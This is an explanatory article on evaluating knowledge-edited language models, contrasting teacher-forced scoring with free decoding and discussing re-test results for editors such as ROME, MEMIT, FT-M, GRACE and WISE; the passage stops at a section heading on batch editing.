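# Teacher-forced scoring and free decoding in the evaluation of edited language models

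## How a fact is edited and how the edit is checked

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing what a trained language model says about a particular fact without retraining the whole model. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong from the start and others go out of date, but retraining a large model for each correction would be far too expensive. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) cite this expense as a motivation in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They mention search models that should keep up with breaking news, and companies that want a model to know about their own products. The definition in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) also requires the edit to leave unrelated knowledge intact.

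Suppose a model gives the wrong name for the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, who was married to Horacio Coppola. An editor, which in this literature means a method, takes the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target text "Horacio Coppola", called the gold answer, and alters the model to make it give that answer. The example comes from QAEdit, a set of questions that *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced for testing editors.

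Researchers have used two methods to check whether an edit worked. The methods differ in what the model has in its input while it produces the answer, and they can give different results for the same edited model.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens in its input, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the input and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special stop token or meets some other stopping condition. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive.

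In the notation of Meng and colleagues, slightly simplified, one step of the loop is

$$P(x_{\text{next}} \mid x_1, \dots, x_E) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y\, h_E)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_E$ are the tokens so far, and $h_E$ is the hidden state at the last token, a vector computed by the model's final layer. The matrix $W_y$ turns this vector into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The prediction depends only on $h_E$, so an editor has to change that vector, either by changing the weights that compute it or by intervening in the computation.

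The Grete Stern example treats each name as a single token, though real models often split names into smaller pieces. The program feeds in the question, and "Horacio" gets the highest probability. The program appends "Horacio" and runs the model again, and now "Coppola" is the most probable token. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding; a program can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. With either method, an early mistake can change the rest of the answer, because the model has to continue from it. If the first token is "Carlos", "Coppola" may never appear.

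### The editors

Locate-then-edit methods look for the weights that carry a fact and then compute a change to those weights. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. To find the right place they ran a model on a factual prompt and then ran it again with noise on the subject's name, which spoiled the answer. They then restored single hidden states to their clean values to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one such module as a lookup table, in which a key vector $k_*$ for the subject retrieves a value vector. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the gold answer, and writes it in with

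$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys of other text (the authors estimate it from Wikipedia) and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, the gap between the new value and the one that the old matrix returns. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and disturbs the other entries as little as possible, in the least-squares sense.

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a safeguard for old knowledge by multiplying the weight change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ for which $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of facts to preserve. Then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$,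 so the old keys still retrieve their old values. The protection is approximate in practice because the method estimates $K_0$ from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treats small eigenvalues as zero.

Constrained fine-tuning is closer to ordinary training. Fine-tuning on the new answer alone tends to damage other knowledge, so an earlier method, FT-L, limits how far the weights can change. Its flaw is that it uses only the prediction at the last token to raise the probability of all the tokens in the answer. FT-M, as Yang and colleagues describe it, fixes this by computing the training loss over the whole gold answer while masking out the prompt.

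Another family of methods trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce the weight changes. MEND's hypernetwork turns the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a better-behaved update. A full gradient matrix would be too large an input, so the hypernetwork transforms the two vectors whose product gives each layer's gradient. Hypernetworks have difficulty with sequential editing, in which one edit follows another on the same model without a reset, because the hypernetwork was trained on the original weights and every edit moves the model further from them. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier hypernetworks break down at around 100 edits. Its editor, RLEdit, trains the hypernetwork by reinforcement learning over whole sequences of edits, with a reward that covers the current fact, a few recent ones and the preservation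 of unrelated answers.

GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory, separate from the pretrained knowledge. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps a codebook of corrections, which it applies to the model's internal representations. WISE keeps pretrained knowledge in a main memory and edits in a side memory, and a router sends each query to one of the two.

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes the weight change in a single step from a hidden state and its gradient. It belongs to none of these families because it doesn't use a hypernetwork, a search for the subject or an external memory.

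### Three things to test

Reliability, which some papers call efficacy, is success on the prompt that the editor used. After the edit, the model should answer "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola".

An editor could pass that test by tying the name to one exact wording. Generalization is success on a paraphrase, here "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", with the same gold answer. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues regard failure on paraphrases as a sign that the edit is superficial and has overfitted to the prompt.

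Locality, or specificity, is the preservation of answers to unrelated questions. The entry for Grete Stern tests this with "When was the clock tower built in London?", whose expected answer is "1859". A model that replied "Horacio Coppola" to everything would have perfect reliability and generalization but would fail this test. The MEMIT paper has a more demanding example, in which the edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player and the test question is what sport Kobe Bryant plays. Meng and colleagues point out in the ROME paper that damage from an edit is most likely to show on such neighbouring subjects. A question about a London clock tower could easily miss that damage.

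Most of the test questions in this literature come from two older datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a question-answering dataset. In the version that the ROME paper uses, each record contains a fact, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. The same paper introduced CounterFact, which contains 21,919 records with false statements to which models assign low probability before the edit, so that an editor gets no credit for a statement the model was already likely to produce.

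### Teacher forcing

Reliability, generalization and locality determine which questions to ask an edited model, but not how to obtain its answers. Some evaluations obtain them with teacher forcing, a technique from training.

During training, a language model learns to predict each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. Under teacher forcing, those earlier tokens always come from the text itself, even where the model would have predicted something else. If the training text is "Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola" and the model favours "Carlos" after "married", the training procedure penalises the error but still uses "Horacio" in the input for the next prediction. The error doesn't carry over into later inputs, so the model can still learn from the rest of the sentence. Yang and colleagues credit teacher forcing with stabilising training for this reason. Teacher forcing is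 also fast, because the complete text is available beforehand and the model can process all the positions in one pass, whereas generation needs a new pass for every token.

Many editors depend on the same device while they make the edit. ROME and MEMIT search for a vector that maximises the probability of the gold answer, FT-M minimises a loss over its tokens, and RLEdit's reward includes its log-probability. For an answer of several tokens, this quantity splits into a sum, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write informally in much this form:

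$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the probability of one answer token, given the prompt $x$ and the correct answer tokens before it. The editor thus fits "Coppola" with "Horacio" already in the context. This is fine when making an edit, because the person making it has to know the answer. But a user who later asks the edited model the question does not supply the answer.

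### Two ways of testing an edit

A tester can reuse the training arrangement. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure: join the question and the gold answer into one input, run the model once, and read off its prediction at each answer position. This is teacher-forced scoring, and the predicted token at position $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v \in V} P_{\theta'}(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

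The alternative is free decoding, in which the model gets the question and nothing else, and continues from its own output. In the greedy version,

$$\tilde{y}_t = \arg\max_{v \in V} P_{\theta'}(v \mid x, \tilde{y}_1, \dots, \tilde{y}_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, 2, \dots$$

In both formulas, $x$ is the prompt, $V$ is the vocabulary and $v$ is any token in it. $P_{\theta'}$ is the probability that the edited model assigns, and $\theta'$ denotes its parameters after the edit, including any added memory. $\arg\max$ selects the token with the highest probability. The gold answer consists of the $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's prediction under teacher forcing, and $\tilde{y}_t$ is the token it produces in free decoding. At $t = 1$ there are no earlier answer tokens, so the model conditions only on $x$.

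The formulas differ only in the tokens after $x$, so they are identical at the first position and remain so until the model makes an error, after which they differ. If every prediction under teacher forcing is correct, greedy decoding from the same prompt will therefore also produce the gold answer as its first $T$ tokens. Feeding in the gold answer can only help a response that contains a mistake. Suppose again that the edited model favours "Carlos" over "Horacio". Under teacher forcing, the input still contains "Horacio", so the model may well predict "Coppola" next and get one token out of two right. In free decoding, the model continues from "Carlos", and most likely both tokens are wrong. Teacher forcing therefore can raise the score if each matching token earns credit, but not if the complete answer must be correct.

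Teacher-forced scoring stops after exactly $T$ predictions, so it does not test what the model would have written next. Free decoding has no such fixed length, so a model might produce "Horacio Coppola" and then add a second, different husband. The tester then has to decide where the answer ends and whether the addition counts against it. Cutting the output after $T$ tokens avoids this decision but still relies on the gold answer for its length.

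The studies test how much of an editor's reported success remains when the edited model has to produce the answer by itself. A re-test may also change the wording of the prompt, the stopping point and the marking, so the studies have to separate the effect of feeding the model the answer from the effects of these other changes.

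## The scoring code that supplies the correct answer

Teacher-forced scoring spread through knowledge-editing research largely because researchers reused each other's test code. Meng, Bau and colleagues published ROME in 2022 and released their test scripts with it. One script, which tests edited models on the question-answering dataset zsRE, puts the gold answer into the model's input. Yang and colleagues reproduce those lines in an appendix, next to similar lines from two later projects, IKE and EasyEdit.

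### What the code does

ROME's script uses teacher forcing. It adds the gold answer's tokens, stored in `target_tok`, to the prompt and takes the most probable token at each answer position. It then computes the share of these predictions that match the gold tokens.

The model can't copy the token it has to predict, because at each position it has access only to the earlier gold tokens.

An adapted copy of the MEMIT project's code, hosted on Hugging Face, prepares zsRE's unrelated questions for the locality test. For each question, a loop builds one test item per answer token. The item's target is that token, and its prompt is the question plus all the gold tokens before it. Liu and colleagues quote a question of this kind, "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", with the answer "Hugo Weaving". If each name is one token, the loop makes one item from the bare question, with the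 target "Hugo", and another from the question followed by "Hugo", with the target "Weaving". A model that would have named a different actor still gets "Hugo" in the second item. The records also have a field for prompts that the model should continue freely, but the loader leaves it empty for every zsRE record.

EasyEdit's code instead appends the whole answer to the prompt, so one run covers all the positions. Both layouts give the same predictions, because an autoregressive model predicts each token using only the tokens before it.

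The score for one prompt is the match ratio. In the notation of the earlier formulas, with $\hat{y}_t$ for the teacher-forced prediction and $y_t$ for the gold token,

$$\text{match ratio} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t = y_t]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t = y_t]$ is 1 if the two tokens agree and 0 otherwise. Its average over all edit prompts is the reported reliability, and its average over paraphrases is the generalization score. *SUIT* (2025), which presents a newer editor, defines its zsRE scores this way under the heading "Token-level partial credit". *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) notes that CounterFact instead compares the probabilities of alternative answers.

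### How other projects took it over

IKE, from 2023, changes no weights and instead puts demonstrations of the new fact into the prompt, relying on the model to follow them. Its test code places the gold answer after the demonstrations and the question, so here too the model predicts each answer token given the correct earlier ones.

EasyEdit is a software package that runs many editors through a common interface. Yang and colleagues used it for all six editors in their study. ZJUNLP's *Evaluate*, the EasyEdit documentation page on scoring, describes the calculation as finding the most probable token at each position, comparing it with the ground truth and averaging the accuracy. One function computes both reliability and generalization. The page does not mention that the model's input includes the gold answer, so a researcher who relied on it could easily mistake the resulting percentage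 for the accuracy of text the model wrote by itself.

According to Yang and colleagues, later work inherited the practice "inadvertently". Their examples include the papers on the editors PMET, EMMET and WISE, and a 2025 study of whether editing can correct a model's hallucinations. They also checked the public code for ROME and IKE in May 2025 and found that the latest versions still used teacher forcing. EasyEdit has since added free decoding as an option, but the older scoring remains in use. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on an editor designed to protect unrelated knowledge, follows EasyEdit's "traditional teacher-forcing evaluation protocol".

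### Reasons to score this way

Teacher forcing spread by inheritance, but it also has practical advantages, most obviously speed. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) puts the typical edit target at fewer than five tokens, while free-decoding tests often let the model write up to 512. Teacher forcing scores the short target in one pass, but a damaged model that writes freely may not stop until it reaches the limit. Over thousands of edits with several prompts each, the difference in computing time is large.

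The tester also doesn't have to decide when an answer ends, because the scoring covers exactly $T$ positions, and doesn't need a second model to judge the response. The same edited model and gold answer give the same score each time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Greedy decoding with exact match is also repeatable, but a judge model's verdict can depend on which model is used and how it is instructed.

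Finally, the match ratio gives partial credit. An edit that gets three of four tokens right scores higher than one that gets none, which helps a researcher tell whether a change to an editor brought its output closer to the target. Exact match gives both edits zero. It also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Liu and colleagues give the example of "MIT" where the gold answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

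The match ratio doesn't solve that last problem, though. Suppose that each word is one token and that the model predicts "MIT" at the first position. The scorer marks this as an error and supplies "Massachusetts" before the next prediction. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model given "Massachusetts" may well predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was, so the correct answer "MIT" would score 3/4. But a model that predicted "Harvard" at the first position could also score 3/4, so the match ratio can't distinguish a correct answer in different words from a wrong one.

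### A wrong answer that earns three fifths

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?" The gold answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", and their diagram treats each word as one token. The edited model would name Beyoncé, who sang it. Under teacher forcing its predictions are these:

| Position | Answer tokens in the input | Gold token | Prediction | Match |
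|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | BC | Beyoncé | no |
| 2 | BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| 3 | BC Jean | and | is | no |
| 4 | BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| 5 | BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

The match ratio is 3/5, although the model never produced either songwriter's name without help. It predicted "Jean" only after the scorer had supplied "BC", and "Gad" only after "Toby". In order, the predictions read "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", which the model would not write. The model predicted each word from a different input, and none of those inputs contained its own earlier predictions.

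In the third row, the model predicts "is" after "BC Jean", which could continue as a good sentence such as "BC Jean is one of the writers". The scorer counts it as an error because the gold answer continues with "and". So teacher forcing does not inflate the model's score at every position.

When the model writes freely, it answers "Beyoncé is the writer", and a model judge gives this 0. The diagram changes the prompt, the decoding, the stopping point and the metric together, so the fall from 3/5 to 0 is not due to free decoding alone. The example is small enough to try two of these changes separately, and the wrong answer earns credit only when teacher forcing is combined with the match ratio. Exact match gives the teacher-forced predictions 0, because two of the five are wrong. The match ratio also gives the free answer 0, because none of its words matches the gold word in the same position.

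### When both methods must agree

As claimed earlier, if every teacher-forced prediction is correct, greedy decoding from the same prompt also produces the gold tokens, $\tilde{y}_t = y_t$, up to position $T$. The proof is by induction. At the first position, both methods condition on $x$ alone, so $\tilde{y}_1 = \hat{y}_1 = y_1$.

Now suppose that greedy decoding has produced the gold tokens up to position $t-1$. Its next input is then identical to the teacher-forced input, and

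$$\tilde{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} P_{\theta'}(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \hat{y}_t = y_t$$

The same argument applies at each later position up to $T$, which proves the claim. Conversely, if greedy decoding produces the whole gold answer, its inputs were the same as the teacher-forced inputs, so every teacher-forced prediction is also correct. Exact match therefore gives the same result under both methods for answers cut at the gold length. In addition to its match ratio, KLOD reports a stricter score for multi-token answers, which counts an answer only if every position is correct. By this proof, greedy decoding from the same prompts should give the same figure if its output is cut at the gold length and marked by exact match.

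The proof requires both runs to use the same model, prompt and tokenization, and to break ties in the same way. The prediction at each position must also depend only on earlier tokens. Ordinary autoregressive models meet this condition, but an editor with added memory could violate it if it used the whole input to determine whether to intervene.

A perfect teacher-forced score guarantees that the model will produce the correct answer only if decoding is also greedy. Suppose, for illustration, that each token of a five-token answer has a probability of 0.6 once the correct earlier tokens are in place. Greedy decoding always gives the full answer because each of these tokens is the most probable one at its position. A program that samples tokens according to their probabilities would produce the full answer only $0.6^5$ of the time, or about 8%.

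Teacher-forced scoring and free decoding give the same score for a one-token answer, as long as the tester looks only at the first token.

With longer answers, the scores can differ only after the first error. Let that error fall at position $k$. Both methods get the first $k-1$ tokens right and make the same mistake at position $k$, because their inputs are still identical. Let $a$ be the number of later positions that match under teacher forcing, and $b$ the number that match in free decoding. Then

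$$\text{difference in match ratio} = \frac{a-b}{T} \le \frac{T-k}{T}$$

In the song example, $k = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, so the difference is 3/5 out of a possible 4/5. If the error falls on the last token, no later positions remain and the difference is zero, but the incomplete answer still earns a match ratio of $(T-1)/T$. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which treats free decoding as a core metric, likewise notes that teacher forcing keeps errors from accumulating.

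### What partial credit does to a percentage

When reliability is computed as a match ratio, a score of 90% means that nine answer tokens in ten were correct, if all the answers have the same length. The share of edits that produced a completely correct answer can be lower. For example, if every answer has four tokens and each token independently has a 90% chance of being correct, that share is $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

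Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the result depends on how they cluster. Take 100 answers of four tokens each, with 40 of the 400 tokens wrong. If the errors fill ten answers completely, the other 90 are correct. If they fall in 40 different answers, only 60 are correct. The same calculation for other lengths gives the following range, always with 90% of tokens correct:

| Tokens per answer | Correct answers if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
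|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% | 90% |

The position of the errors also affects the match ratio in free decoding. Suppose that 40 of the 100 four-token answers have one teacher-forced error each, on the last token. Free decoding makes the same errors in the same places, so its match ratio is also 90%. If the 40 errors are on the first token instead, the teacher-forced match ratio is still 90%, and the share of fully correct answers is still 60%. But in free decoding those 40 answers start with the wrong token, and if none of their later tokens match either, the match ratio falls to 60%.

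The "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" example suggests that the second pattern is more likely. Producing the first token of a name depends on knowing the fact, while the rest may follow from the name itself. An editor that fails to install the fact would therefore tend to fail at the first token, where feeding in the correct answer can hide the most.

### Leaked content and leaked length

Yang and colleagues describe the gold answer as leaking into the test through both its content, since the model receives the correct tokens, and its length, since scoring stops where the gold answer stops. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on an editor for long sequences of edits, removes only the content leak. It uses greedy free decoding, so the model continues from its own tokens, but it fixes the output length at the number of gold tokens and then computes the match ratio.

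Yang and colleagues give an example of what a length limit can conceal. To the question "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", with the gold answer "April 1st", an edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The response gets a perfect score if it is cut to the length of the gold answer, but the whole sentence contains two dates. The induction proof does not rule out such cases because it covers only the first $T$ tokens. Any text can follow those tokens in a response that scores perfectly under either method.

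A tester could partly check whether the model would stop after the answer without running the model again. When the input contains the whole gold answer, the same forward pass also predicts the token after it, which the match ratio leaves out. The tester could record whether this prediction is a stop token. If the model predicted every answer token correctly, this is also the token that greedy decoding would produce next. The check would be inconclusive, since a full stop or a line break may also be a proper ending, but it could reveal some models that are about to continue.

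A length limit can also penalise a correct answer in free decoding. If a model replied "The song's writers are BC Jean and Toby Gad", a cut after five words would leave "The song's writers are BC", which has no word in the right position. The limit favours models that reproduce the gold answer at once, as editors train them to do, over models that answer in a sentence.

Before Yang and colleagues criticized teacher forcing, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) objected in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* that existing evaluations used only the next few tokens after a prompt. Their test, LEME, has edited models write longer passages and rates these with a machine-rated survey and a classifier, which correlates well with human ratings. They designed it to extend the usual measures, including efficacy, generalization and locality, to long texts, but its results had very little relationship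 with the short-form scores. ROME and MEMIT made consistent edits within a limited scope but suffered much more from factual drift than other editors. This weak relationship between long-form and short-form results doesn't establish how much the fed-in answer contributed, because LEME changed the task and the rating method as well as the length of the text.

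## Six editors re-tested on ordinary questions

Yang and colleagues presented *The Mirage of Model Editing* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna in July 2025. They ran six editors (FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on three open models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. They scored the edited models with the older procedure, which they call synthetic evaluation, and with their own framework, WILD. Synthetic evaluation uses teacher forcing on the bare question and takes the match ratio as the score. In WILD, the model answers an ordinary question-answering prompt without help. According to their abstract, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, against 96.8% "previously reported".

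### The QAEdit questions

CounterFact tests whether an editor can install a false statement. Someone who maintains a model usually wants to replace a wrong answer with the right one, and QAEdit is closer to that situation. Its questions and answers come from three datasets that researchers already used to test what language models know.

| Source | Questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia |
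| TriviaQA | 11,313 | trivia websites |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | short, difficult factual questions collected by OpenAI |
| Total | 19,249 | |

TriviaQA supplies nearly three fifths of the set. The questions cover ten subject areas. Art and culture is the largest, with 5,277 questions, while economics and business has only 463. Typical questions are "Which award did Reza Aslan receive in 2014?" and "What kind of beer is St. Pauli Girl?"

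ROME and MEMIT require the subject of each question to be identified, in addition to the question and its answer. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the subject after showing it five worked examples. From "Who is the Haitz's law named after?", for instance, it should return "Haitz's law". GPT-4 also wrote the paraphrases used to test generalization, and the researchers checked some of these by hand. To test locality, they paired each question with a random one from zsRE, so a question about a London clock tower was paired with one about Grete Stern.

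They scored each editor only on questions that the unedited model got wrong, so that answers the model could already give didn't count toward the editor's score. For the experiments with many edits in a row, they used only QAEdit questions that all the unedited models got wrong.

### The four settings of WILD

WILD differs from synthetic evaluation in four settings:

| Setting | Synthetic evaluation | WILD |
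|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the bare question | an instruction, then the question |
| Decoding | teacher forcing | free decoding |
| End of the answer | the length of the gold answer | a stop token or another preset stop sign |
| Score | match ratio | model judge or exact match |

The prompt opens with the instruction "Please answer the question:", gives the question after the letter Q, and ends with the letter A and a colon, after which the model begins its answer. Yang and colleagues took this prompt from a common test format and use it to represent the many contexts in which a model might receive a question.

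The editor's input did not include this instruction. It consisted of the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target "Horacio Coppola". Synthetic evaluation tests reliability by repeating exactly that question, while WILD asks the same question with new text around it. WILD's reliability test therefore also measures generalization to a small extent, which puts editors at a disadvantage if they tie a correction closely to the original input.

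The model then writes its answer by greedy decoding, and anything it adds after "Horacio Coppola" becomes part of the response.

For QAEdit the judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. It receives the question, the gold answer and the complete response, and returns one letter meaning correct or incorrect. Its instructions illustrate the standard with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. "sasha and malia obama" is correct despite the order and the missing capitals, as is a full sentence that names both daughters. Incorrect answers include "Malia" alone, which leaves out half the answer, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", which adds a false name.

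The instructions also reject a response that gives "Malia and Sasha" four times over. That response contains the right answer and nothing false, and a person reading it would still learn the names. WILD treats it as a failure because a working model shouldn't talk like that. The rule matters for the results, since edited models often do repeat themselves, and it means that a WILD score counts clean answers. The number of responses that contain the new fact somewhere may be higher. (How far to trust a model judge is a separate question, which later studies take up.)

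On 4 March 2025 the maintainers of EasyEdit announced that they had added the framework alongside the original teacher-forced scoring. They thanked Wanli Yang, the paper's first author, for contributing it.

### One edit at a time

In the single-edit experiments, each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model. This is the easiest condition for an editor, because no earlier edit can interfere.

Yang and colleagues ran five of the editors on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 random questions from QAEdit, and obtained these reliability scores:

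| Editor | Synthetic evaluation | WILD | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 52.8% | 47.2 |
| ROME | 98.5% | 55.6% | 42.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 52.9% | 43.6 |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.8 |
| WISE | 90.8% | 10.8% | 80.0 |
| Mean | 97.1% | 34.4% | 62.7 |

The first column gives partial credit for single tokens and the second does not, so some of the drop would appear even if the models behaved identically in both tests.

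For FT-M, though, partial credit explains almost none of the drop. Its match ratio is 100.0%, so by the induction argument given earlier, greedy decoding from the same bare question would also begin with the complete gold answer nearly every time. Feeding in the answer therefore hides very few of FT-M's mistakes on the original prompt. The other half of its success disappears because the prompt changes, the model keeps generating after the answer, or the judge rejects something in the output.

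The older scoring also fails to distinguish between the editors. All of them score above 90%, and GRACE ranks second. Under WILD, GRACE produced no acceptable answers and ROME came first. ROME leads FT-M and MEMIT by less than three points, though, and with 3,000 questions the sampling error on each score is up to about two points either way, so the order of those three means little. The gap between them and the two memory-based editors is far too large to be chance.

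Yang and colleagues say that the scores of GRACE and WISE fall so much mainly because their edited models give the correct answer and then continue with wrong information. This explanation fits WISE better than GRACE. On Llama-3-8b, GRACE already fails once the instruction is added to the prompt, before any extra text can spoil the response.

The 38.5% and 96.8% in the abstract are means over the same six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat. The 96.8% comes from the paper's own run of the older scoring, although the words "previously reported" suggest an average of results from earlier papers. This makes the comparison stronger because only the evaluation changes, whereas published results come from different models, datasets and settings, any of which could have produced a gap.

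A mean over six editors also depends heavily on which six they are. Without GRACE and WISE, the WILD mean on Llama-2-7b-chat rises from 38.5% to about 52%. The average for the two omitted editors follows from these figures:

$$\frac{6 \times 38.5 - 4 \times 52}{2} \approx 11.5$$

They therefore averaged a little over 11%. Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that both fell below 5%, but their own results contradict this. Two editors below 5% can't average 11%, and WISE scored 10.8% on Llama-3-8b. Still, a single edit produced an acceptable answer about half the time for the editors that change the model's own weights, and seldom for the two with added memory. As a typical success rate, 38.5% is too low for ROME and far too high for GRACE.

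On zsRE, which researchers had used for years, the mean fell from around 96% under synthetic evaluation to 43.8% under WILD. On QAEdit, which was new, it fell to 38.9%, only about five points lower than on zsRE. Because the score dropped by more than 50 points even on the older dataset, new and harder questions cannot be the main cause of the low scores.

### A thousand edits in a row

In practice, corrections would accumulate in one model rather than each being made to a fresh copy, and each would have to still hold after later edits. Yang and colleagues therefore applied 1,000 edits in sequence, one question at a time, without resetting the model, and then tested the result. They stopped at 1,000 because the existing editors do much worse beyond that.

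These are the reliability scores on QAEdit, in per cent. The means are calculated from the rows above them, and MEND has no entry for Llama-3-8b.

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat, synthetic | Llama-2-7b-chat, WILD | Mistral-7b, synthetic | Mistral-7b, WILD | Llama-3-8b, synthetic | Llama-3-8b, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3 | 53.1 | 96.0 | 45.4 | 92.5 | 22.9 |
| WISE | 80.2 | 19.5 | 73.5 | 6.0 | 52.6 | 7.2 |
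| GRACE | 37.0 | 1.5 | 41.6 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 2.2 |
| ROME | 11.4 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Mean | 38.6 | 12.4 | 37.1 | 8.9 | 37.1 | 6.5 |

ROME and MEMIT, which led or nearly led the single-edit test, collapse here under either kind of scoring. ROME's match ratio on Llama-2-7b-chat is 11.4%, so the edited model misses almost nine answer tokens in ten even with the correct earlier tokens in its input. Because the teacher-forced score is so low, the old test would also have shown that the model was broken if it had been run after 1,000 such edits.

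FT-M and WISE are the editors for which the choice of scoring changes the conclusion. On Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M scores 97.3% under synthetic evaluation, which looks like a solved problem, but 53.1% under WILD. WISE was built for long sequences of edits. Its synthetic score of 80.2% would support the claim that it handles them, but it answers fewer than one question in five correctly under WILD.

If every gold answer had five tokens, feeding in the answer could account for at most about 11 of the 44 points in FT-M's drop. A match ratio of 97.3% leaves 2.7% of the tokens wrong, and if each error fell in a different answer, $5 \times 2.7 = 13.5\%$ of the answers would contain one. At least 86.5% would then be right throughout, and greedy decoding from the bare question would reproduce them in full. FT-M scores only 53.1% under WILD, so at least 33 points would have to come from the new prompt,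 the text after the answer or the judge. Shorter answers would make that share larger. The same calculation sets no useful limit for WISE. About 20% of its tokens are wrong, so nearly every five-token answer could contain an error, and teacher forcing could be hiding most of the failures.

FT-M averages 40.5% under WILD across the three models. Yang and colleagues call the remaining editors nearly unusable and give their average reliability as 9.3%, but that figure includes FT-M. The other editors average under 3%.

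The older datasets give a similar picture. The following figures, also in per cent, are averages over the three models after 1,000 edits from each dataset:

| Editor | zsRE, synthetic | zsRE, WILD | CounterFact, synthetic | CounterFact, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 91.3 | 33.2 | 84.7 | 40.3 |
| WISE | 67.1 | 11.0 | 51.7 | 14.7 |
| GRACE | 31.1 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| ROME | 4.4 | 0.8 | 37.3 | 8.2 |
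| MEMIT | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MEND scored zero on both datasets. ROME departs from the QAEdit pattern on CounterFact, where it keeps a match ratio of 37.3%. The gap between synthetic evaluation and WILD is especially wide on Llama-3-8b, where ROME scores 48.4% under the first and 2.2% under the second. So the old scoring sometimes overstates how well ROME still works after many edits, depending on the dataset.

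Scores also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. FT-M averaged 33.2% on zsRE, but it scored 51.7% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 46.5% on Mistral-7b and only 1.3% on Llama-3-8b. Its match ratio on Llama-3-8b was 87.9%, so the two measures differ by more than 86 points for the same edited model.

Paraphrasing the questions made little difference. On QAEdit under WILD, FT-M averages 40.5% on the original questions and 37.1% on paraphrases, while WISE averages 10.9% and 9.8%. ROME and MEMIT stay below 1% on every model. FT-M's successful edits apparently don't depend on one wording of the question, which makes sense for answers that had already held up under a change of prompt.

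GRACE scores 6.1% on paraphrases and 1.8% on the edited questions. Both figures are small, but paraphrases score higher on all three models. This may be because GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues selected questions that the unedited models got wrong, but an unedited model may still answer a reworded version correctly. If a paraphrase fails to trigger GRACE's stored correction, the original model answers and is occasionally right, so the edits may contribute little to the 6.1%.

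The long sequences also damaged answers to unrelated questions for every editor except GRACE, on at least some models.

### Editing in larger batches

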